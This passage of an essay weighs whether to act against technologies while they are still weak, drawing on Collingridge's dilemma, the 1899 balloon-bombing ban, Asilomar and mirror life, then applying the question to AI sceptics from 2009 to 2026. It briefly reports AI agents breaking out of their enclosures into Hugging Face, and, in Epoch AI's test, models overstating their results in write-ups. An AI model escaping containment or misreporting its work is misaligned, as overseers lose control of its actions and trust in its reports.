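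Muehlhauser would ideally run experiments that test several forecasting methods on many long-range questions, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result. In 2019 he knew of no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the problems he had listed, and nobody seems to have published one on technology since. The closest work is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts with stated probabilities up to 25 years ahead and reported the long-range results with his colleagues in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Both are political questions, and nuclear weapons already existed when the forecasts were made.

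A study of old journals would not require waiting ten years. Its main difficulty would be finding out what happened to technologies that people once feared but that came to nothing, because hardly anyone kept writing about them.

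## Whether to act while a technology is still weak

Even if people knew exactly how often a technology's weakness is misleading, they could not decide from that alone whether to act while it is weak, because the decision also depends on what early action can achieve. Premise 4 holds that early action can achieve too little or costs too much. A sceptic who has lost the argument that the danger is distant can still defend this premise, since early work could be wasted even if the danger were fairly near.

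### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still control a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that many later writers cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, which includes several ways around it.

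Collingridge's own example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but whole cities depend on cars. The second half of the dilemma is lock-in, which also kept the internet on 32-bit addresses. Only the first half, the difficulty of foreseeing harms, supports premise 4, because it implies that early action is guesswork.

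Societies can control technologies well, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in old ways. An engineer who knows the fuel and materials used in a new factory process can predict much of what it will emit. Regulators also succeeded when they acted late. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers cut emissions, and the air improved. Late control works only where the damage can be undone, so it is a poor model for a harm that spreads by itself.

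Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He advised people to keep several technical options open, to prefer designs that still work tolerably when something goes wrong, and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because they lacked both the foresight and the instruments. Croy would settle for including some easily corrected designs among those under development.

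Croy is right that the correct amount of flexibility is unknowable, but people can often still keep a little. For example, an office that rents its first photocopier doesn't need to predict which fault will appear.

### When early work pays

A small model shows what people who argue about premise 4 disagree on. Suppose that early work on protection costs 1 unit, and that it saves 10 if the danger comes and the work proves relevant to it. Let p be the probability that the danger comes, and q the probability that the work is relevant if it does. The expected saving is 10pq, so early work pays when

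10pq > 1.

| p | q | Expected saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Act |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | Act |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Wait |

The observers in the first two rows agree about the danger and the cost but reach opposite conclusions. When p = 0.2, the break-even value of q is 0.5, and few people could say confidently whether a particular piece of early work has a q above or below that.

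Stuart Russell's best-known comparison concerns p. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and receives an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The reply is absurd because the aliens have announced their visit. The announcement sets p at 1, so preparing is worthwhile if the work has more than a one in ten chance of being relevant. Russell was writing about AI, and a critic can reasonably object that there has been no comparable announcement about AI.

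The other reply is that people who start early don't know what to work on. Michael Littman suggested this by comparing them to engineers designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He was in effect claiming that q is close to zero. If q is 0.05, early work loses money even when the aliens in Russell's comparison are certain to come. Neither comparison offers evidence about q. Russell's readers tend to assume that somebody would find something useful to do in thirty years, and Littman chose an example in which nobody could.

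The alien example also shows that q depends on the kind of work done. A ministry that spent the first decade designing weapons against creatures it had never seen would probably waste its money. It could do better by building telescopes, storing food and deciding who would speak for humanity, which would all be useful against many kinds of alien.

The same reasoning supports Collingridge's remedies, such as keeping a design easy to change. Suppose that doing so costs 0.2 and saves only 4 if the danger comes, but has a 90% chance of helping whatever form the danger takes. If the danger has a 20% chance of coming (p = 0.2), the expected saving is 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 3.6 times the cost. A specialised defence that costs 1 and saves 10, but has only a 40% chance of helping if the danger comes (q = 0.4), has an expected saving of 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than its cost.

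People who wait usually learn something, which the model so far leaves out. Suppose that q is 0.6 now and would be 0.8 in five years. Acting now brings a net gain of 0.2, and acting in five years brings 0.6, so a sceptic can accept that the danger is real and still sensibly wait. But if a quarter of the danger falls within those five years, the gain from waiting drops to about 0.25, barely above the 0.2 from acting now. Waiting is most attractive when people are learning quickly and the danger is very unlikely to arrive in the meantime.

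### Bombs from balloons

The First Peace Conference at The Hague, in 1899, is an unusually clear test because governments restricted a weapon before anyone could use it well. Russia proposed a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. A sub-committee voted to make the ban permanent, but William Crozier, a captain in the American army, then persuaded the full committee to limit the ban to five years.

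Crozier supported a temporary ban because existing balloons drifted with the wind. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2026) quotes his official report, in which he wrote that bombs from such balloons might hit people who had nothing to do with the fighting and would give the attacker no practical advantage. Austria had run into this problem in 1849, when it floated bombs towards besieged Venice and the wind blew some of them back over its own troops.

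He opposed a permanent ban because nobody had experience with the weapon. He argued that a steerable balloon might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle, shortening the war and sparing everyone who was not at that point. Holls, another member of the American delegation, explains in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that the five-year limit preserved "liberty of action" as inventors made progress. A Russian delegate asked for ten years but accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

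In some later accounts, Crozier fought for a permanent ban. Holls, who was there, credits him with the time limit, and the record of the debates supports this. Crozier had at first voted for the permanent version, which may explain the confusion.

Crozier's argument was a good one for 1899, and it resembles the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. His prediction that armies able to steer their aircraft would use them to hit other armies was worse. By 1917 crews could steer bombers to London, but they could not drop bombs accurately once there.

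The ban took effect in September 1900 and lapsed on 4 September 1905. *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, shows that China ratified it with less than ten months left to run. The ban applied only to wars in which every belligerent had joined it. Russia and Japan both had, so it bound them throughout the fighting of 1904 and 1905, until the day before they signed a peace treaty. Neither had an aircraft that could have bombed the other to much effect, so their compliance is little evidence that the ban restrained anyone.

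By the second conference, in 1907, steerable airships were flying. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *The Peace Convention*, a news cable from that August in Papers Past, reported that thirty powers supported Belgium in committee, that France and Russia were among five that opposed it, and that Germany would agree only if everybody did. The conference adopted a new declaration, to run until the close of a third conference.

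Twenty-seven of the 44 states accepted the declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons, but most of the states with aircraft did not. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Both had negligible military air programmes. France, which led the world in military aviation, refused to sign, as did Germany and Russia, which were building up their fleets. Italy also stayed out, so the declaration did not apply when one of its pilots dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911. The third conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. In 1942 the American War Department announced that it would not observe it.

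In *Aerial Bombardment*, the American legal scholar M. W. Royse (1928) argued that no power in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that conferences succeed only in banning weapons that do not work well. One of his examples was poison, which endangered the army that used it. By contrast, the United States refused in 1856 to give up privateers, the private ships that governments licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels, because its navy was small.

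A less famous vote from 1899, on banning automatic rifles, supports him. Holls records nine states in favour, six against and six abstaining, with Russia the only great power in favour. No country had yet adopted automatic rifles, and they were as untried as bombing from the air, but officers could already see how they would use them. Delegates agreed easily to the balloon ban because balloons looked useless, and newness alone would not have been enough.

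Royse's thesis does not easily explain why the same conference banned expanding bullets. Royse counts them as ineffective, but Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, told the conference that his army needed a bullet able to stop a charging man and that its ordinary one often failed to. Britain at first refused to join the ban, then accepted it in 1907. In 1995 governments also agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, although several armies had been developing them. A defender of the thesis could answer that neither weapon was vital. But if giving up a weapon is taken as proof that it was not vital, no evidence could count against the thesis.

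A weaker version of his claim fits the cases better. States will promise early to do without a weapon they don't expect to need, and they tend to keep the promise as long as they still don't expect to need it. In the model, q therefore has to include both the chance that early planners target the right danger and the chance that the people who matter will still comply once the weapon works. The delegates of 1899 did foresee bombs falling on civilians, but their measure also had to hold once bombing worked. If the first chance is 80% and the second is 25%, q is only 0.2.

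The second conference also made a smaller change. At France's suggestion, the delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" to an existing rule that forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, so that it covered attacks from the air. States with aircraft accepted the addition because it did not single aircraft out. It outlasted the balloon ban in practice but achieved little. By 1928 Royse considered "undefended" an obsolete test, and a commission of jurists had already proposed asking whether the target was military.

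### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No one had been hurt, and no one knew whether the experiments could cause harm. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. By contrast, Leo Szilard's attempt in 1939 to keep research on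 chain reactions out of the journals failed because of a single refusal.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the scientists replaced the pause with graded rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The meeting kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous disease organisms. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these principles into conditions for its grants.

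The rules then loosened as evidence came in. Researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and specialists concluded that nobody was likely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. In one test, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several times after that, and by 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

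The fear that prompted the pause was therefore largely a false alarm, and acting on it slowed some research. In 1978 the rules required a Harvard team working on human insulin to use the highest level of containment, so it took its experiment to Porton Down, a British government site built for work on germ weapons. The experiment failed. A rival team avoided the strictest rules by making its insulin gene chemically, and it produced human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole episode. But the delays lasted a few years at most, because the restrictions were designed with a way to end them. A permanent ban in 1974 would have looked much worse by 1982.

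Critics complain mainly about the agenda. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The Soviet Union had just begun a secret programme that would use the new methods to make more dangerous germs. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study how societies govern science, argued that the scientists at Asilomar had defined the problem so narrowly that they could claim to solve it themselves. The narrow agenda is probably why the meeting needed only four days. It also limits what we can infer from the result, because rules that work on researchers who want to be safe may not restrain a government trying to build a weapon.

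Favourable circumstances helped even in controlling accidents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists the dangers of research itself among those that societies have managed relatively well. At first only a modest number of laboratories could do this work, and many of them depended on the same funder. They also did not risk losing a war by being careful, whereas the states that refused the balloon declaration in 1907 feared that restraint might lead to defeat.

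### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the reversed form. A mirror organism would be made entirely of reversed molecules, and nobody has come close to building one.

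In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. A mirror bacterium might escape both, and in the worst case spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away and would need major technical advances. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence appeared that mirror organisms would be safe. Several of the 38 had themselves worked towards making mirror cells.

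They therefore accepted the first two premises of the argument from present weakness but rejected its conclusion. One reason was that the danger, if real, could not be cleaned up afterwards as car exhaust was, because nobody can recall an organism multiplying in the soil. The other was that little would be lost by stopping now. No company sells anything made by mirror cells, and few scientists have built careers on them.

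The model justifies early action almost too easily. If acting early costs 1 and could save 10,000 instead of 10, it is worthwhile whenever pq exceeds one in ten thousand. With a large enough loss, the formula justifies nearly any precaution against nearly any danger, including many that cannot all be worth taking. The model is more useful for comparing different limits on the same research.

Little would be lost by not making whole mirror organisms, and the authors wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since mirror-image drugs might last longer in the body. The decision is harder for the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make such drugs much cheaper, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Researchers have disagreed about whether research should stop short of building one.

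Some scientists think that any limit is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to banning the transistor out of fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror bacterium is so remote that alarm about it could harm useful chemistry more than it reduces any real threat. Ellington's comparison is a fair objection to a ban on mirror ribosomes, which, like transistors, are a component with many uses. It is weaker against a ban on the finished organism, because hardly anyone has offered a good reason to make a mirror bacterium.

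The critics have a better point about evidence. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so the warning rests on what biologists know about ordinary immunity and on experiments with separate mirror molecules. That is a weakness, but a smaller one than in 1974, when Berg's group could say only that something might go wrong. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) explains how mirror bacteria could cause harm.

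So far the response to mirror life has consisted mostly of meetings and recommendations. Scientists discussed it in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on threats to humanity and noted that governments still had no international plan for it. The restraint is voluntary and has not been seriously tested, because nobody can make mirror life yet.

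Royse's thesis suggests that restraint will be tested when a mirror organism looks both feasible and useful. A germ that threatened its makers as much as anyone else would resemble the poisons that armies were content to give up. The resemblance is encouraging but far from conclusive, since the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon despite the obvious danger to its own people.

### Which early measures lasted

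The early measures that fared best did not depend on a detailed forecast. Asilomar's principle of matching precautions to the apparent risk is still in use, and so are the local experiment review committees that the NIH told universities to set up. But the containment levels required for each experiment in 1976 were out of date within a few years.

Nuclear power and airlines offer more evidence for general precautions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes both as too complicated for anyone to predict every way they might fail. Their designers responded with several layers of protection, so that one failure would be unlikely to cause a disaster. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, but so little radiation escaped that the expected number of deaths is zero. At Chernobyl, where the design was dangerous and the operators reckless, the expected number is about 4,000.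 The layers were worth having even though nobody had foreseen the exact sequence of mistakes at either plant.

Early measures did worse when they needed the continuing consent of people who stood to gain from the technology. The balloon ban is the clearest case. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, but nobody had a comparable way to hold France or Germany to the ban.

It also mattered whether a restriction lapsed or continued when people failed to agree again. The ban of 1899 ended automatically, so its supporters had to win a second vote in less favourable conditions. The NIH rules stayed in place until somebody produced a reason to relax them, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommends the same arrangement for mirror organisms. A restriction that continues by default can survive a period of uncertainty, but it cannot make up for parties that never joined.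 The declaration of 1907 also had no fixed end date, and it has been in force for more than a century without preventing any air raids.

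## The argument applied to AI, 2009 to 2026

In February 2009 leading AI researchers met at Asilomar to consider where their field might lead, at the request of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA there 34 years earlier. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site partly for this history, but that the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced fast and urgent developments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

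The panel doubted that computers would ever design increasingly intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. It suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, later summed up the mood as favouring careful study but no urgent action, which is closer to delaying action than to dismissing the risk. He reported that about five years after the meeting, many AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

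The panel rejected the argument from present weakness altogether for one smaller danger, the use of AI in malicious software. Its members knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI this way, but they recommended research on defences before any evidence appeared. The advice was sound, although it took a long time to matter. Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The panel had imagined software that would study its victims for a long time and then act in secret, but the Centre described familiar attacks that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, so ordinary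 security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Nobody has lost control of AI on the scale the panel discussed. Someone who took "no high urgency" to mean "not within fifteen years" would have been right. But the panel gave no date, and the slow progress that reassured its members has since sped up.

### From failed tasks to missing abilities

Andrew Ng was a member of that panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. In February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work on it productively. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to committees on the subject but did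 not want to be on one.

Ng gave machine translation as evidence that AI was still far from human level. Programs that translated English into Chinese had learned from nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

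The weakness lasted about three years. In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft reported that their system matched professional translators when translating news in the other direction, from Chinese into English. Other researchers soon found that judges still preferred the human versions when they read whole documents instead of single sentences, but "much worse than people" was no longer a fair description.

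Ng was right that better translation needed new ideas. One of the most important was the transformer, which a team at Google published 28 months after his interview and which underlies nearly all of today's language models. He was also right that people learn very differently from machines, since language models are still trained on far more text than any person reads. But programs became good translators despite that difference, so it was poor evidence about what machines would soon be able to do.

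In a written answer republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng added that AI was still very limited and that nearly all its value came from supervised learning, in which people label the examples a program learns from. This changed quickly too, and language models now learn mainly by predicting words in unlabelled text.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the longest series of such claims. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported in April 2017 that he thought machines were decades from matching human intelligence. In early 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that the cleverest AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about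 20 hours, while a car could not learn to drive itself properly after millions of hours of simulated practice. He suggested leaving long-term planning and human reasoning aside until researchers could reproduce what cats do.

Progress did not follow that order. AI became good at abstract reasoning without first matching a cat's abilities. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems are false. An unreleased Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Driverless taxis also now carry passengers in several American cities, although they needed far more than 20 hours of practice.

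In Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), LeCun argued that fear of powerful AI was largely imaginary because AI had not even reached the level of a cat. That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI urged people to learn how to control machines much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that he would first want "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* lists four things he said cats have and AI lacks: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason, and the ability to plan.

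Three of the four would be hard to defend today. Assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, models prove theorems, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun's case is still strongest on the physical world. In July 2026, he called language models a dead end and explained why he had left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to predict how the world behaves, at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

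LeCun's latest version of the argument includes a calculation, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, for a total of 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore seen as much raw data as the largest models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

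The comparison is based on the number of bytes, regardless of their content. Much of what a child sees each second repeats the second before, and people blind from birth reach human-level intelligence without visual data. Even if LeCun is right about text, the leading companies also train their models on images and by trial and error on practical tasks. His claim resembles Rutherford's about the energy of the atom, which was sound for one method. LeCun is looking for another method, and if AMI Labs succeeds soon, human-level AI will have been closer than his earlier remarks suggested.

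Over these years the sceptics' examples have moved from tasks that machines could not do, such as translating well, to abilities that machines are said to lack. Some earlier examples, such as Ng's point about learning and LeCun's cat, were already claims about abilities. Sceptics may be replacing each example once a machine has dealt with it or, more charitably, they may have discovered which tasks were poor tests of the ability they had in mind. Either way, the newer claims are harder to check. Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, published in 2016, said there were no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that none were likely soon. Agents now pursue a goal for hours, but people give them the goal, so whether this refutes the statement depends on what "self-sustaining" means.

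### Doubts that do not rest on weakness

Current sceptics often combine the argument from AI's present weakness with others that would still apply if AI became strong. Besides making the first argument, Marcus asked in his September 2026 post for a detailed account of how extinction would happen, and complained that the people who predict it know little about how wars work. That demand is fair, but it doesn't help estimate when AI will gain any particular ability.

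*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus said in October that AI would cost lives and that leaving companies to police themselves was not enough. He made his most useful argument from weakness in an older interview, Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*, where he said that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". This was a claim about the rate of improvement, so it could be tested against later results. Those results have mostly contradicted it, though he could answer that much of the later progress came from what companies added to the language models.

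The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport was blunter the same September. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. As the title shows, he does not infer from this that their work is harmless.

LeCun had "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face break-in. He told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the enclosures meant to hold them were badly designed, so such incidents were entirely preventable. This argument defends premise 3, the claim that people will respond in time, and again does not depend on AI being weak. In making it, he concedes that the agents were capable enough to get out.

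The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), objects to how the AI industry has framed the debate. He thinks journalists have trusted predictions of extinction because the people making them build the technology, and that the companies encourage a myth of their own genius. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not probabilities. This is a good reason to give insiders' testimony less weight, but it also applies to their reassurances, such as Ng's 2015 dismissal, which he introduced with the words "For those of us shipping AI technology".

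Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University offer the most developed alternative, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even an extremely capable system would change society slowly enough for people to adapt.

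Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Slow adoption is a much better reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and courts than to dismiss the dangers of hacking, because criminals can use an AI agent whether or not hospitals have adopted one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools, and that people should concentrate on limiting what AI systems have the power to do. AI companies are a harder case for their argument, because these companies adopt AI in their own research very quickly.

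### How fast a low score can rise

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the models lack, as LeCun argues, the ability to learn about an unfamiliar world from a little experience.

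By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra.

A score near zero is weak evidence of how far a system has to go. If winning a game takes 20 correct moves in a row, a player who gets each move right 80% of the time wins about 1% of games, while a player who is right 98% of the time wins about 67%. As the error rate falls steadily from 20% to 2%, someone who counts only wins sees almost no progress and then a leap. Counting errors per move would give a much better idea of the distance left.

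Developers know the format of these tests and can train for it, and the 30-point gap between Astra's two results shows how much scores depend on the software around a model. The games also do not measure the ability to do harm. Even so, they show that complete failure in March was not evidence that success was years away.

Experts' forecasts have also moved earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The 2016 survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cited put the comparable date at about 2060. The expected wait fell by about 20 years in the seven years between the surveys.

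### What AI still cannot do in AI research

If AI could do all the work of improving AI, progress might become very fast, but people are still needed to invent new methods. On 7 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did not fully solve the task even though they already knew about the human method.

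Epoch AI used a single invention, and its inventors presumably also had failures that nobody published. But this is better evidence for the sceptics than a comparison with cats, because it measures a shortfall in something that affects how fast AI improves.

Choosing experiments seems to be less of an obstacle. In *TasteVal*, also from October, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose and interpreted the experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them. On each task, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt. A model can therefore be very good at searching among known kinds of idea but still poor at producing a new one.

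OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff probably give agents the tasks they think agents can manage, so the share of all research that agents could do is likely lower.

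The tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 92% | 12.5 times |

The first doubling of the share adds little, but the second adds a great deal. The same formula applies to neutrons in a pile of uranium, with k in place of a. An observer should therefore expect a modest effect on the pace of research whether AI is about to take over most of the work or will be stuck at half for decades.

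The calculation overstates the speedup because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, which AI can't do for them. If waiting takes 30% of the time and nothing shortens it, research can never go more than about 3.3 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. The tasks that remain may also be the hardest, as Bar-Hillel found in translation.

### Feedback that outsiders can only partly see

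In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave different accounts of how much AI was already speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

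In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November and based on internal data, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, an ability expected to take six years at the earlier pace would take three.

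Both accounts could be accurate. They concern different companies and measure different things, since AI improves fastest on well-specified tasks. Anthropic might gain from appearing to be ahead, but METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which makes exaggeration less likely. Google's account has since become less clear, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

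Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, the outside evaluator, had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning, so a sceptic and a critic could both read the published assessment without changing their minds. Even so, readers know far more than anyone outside the American programme knew about the chain reaction in 1942, when the values of k were secret.

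Five days later Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is closer to a limiting quantity. On 22 November OpenAI released a record of this loss for its models. METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025, when the usual formulas would have implied a slowdown. Like k, the loss changes before the useful effects appear. But physicists knew that a chain reaction would sustain itself at k = 1, while nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous, or whether such a value exists. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities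 are often imprecise.

### Is nuclear history a fair comparison?

People often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Researchers who make it point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Critics answer that a nuclear weapon is a physical object, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Uranium is also easier for inspectors to track than software. And governments still disagree about the danger of AI, though hardly anyone doubted the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.

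Most of these objections are aimed at people who want to copy nuclear institutions, such as the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Hatz finds that many scholars use nuclear history in ways that require much less similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Some borrow ideas, as in one proposal that adapts deterrence theory to suggest that rival states might each refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because the others could sabotage the attempt. Others study failures, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

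The argument from present weakness assumes that a technology with no useful effects must be far from having terrible ones. The nuclear chain reaction is enough to disprove that as a general claim, but it cannot show that AI has a threshold of the same kind. Hatz also notes that it is hard to learn from a single history that nobody can rerun.

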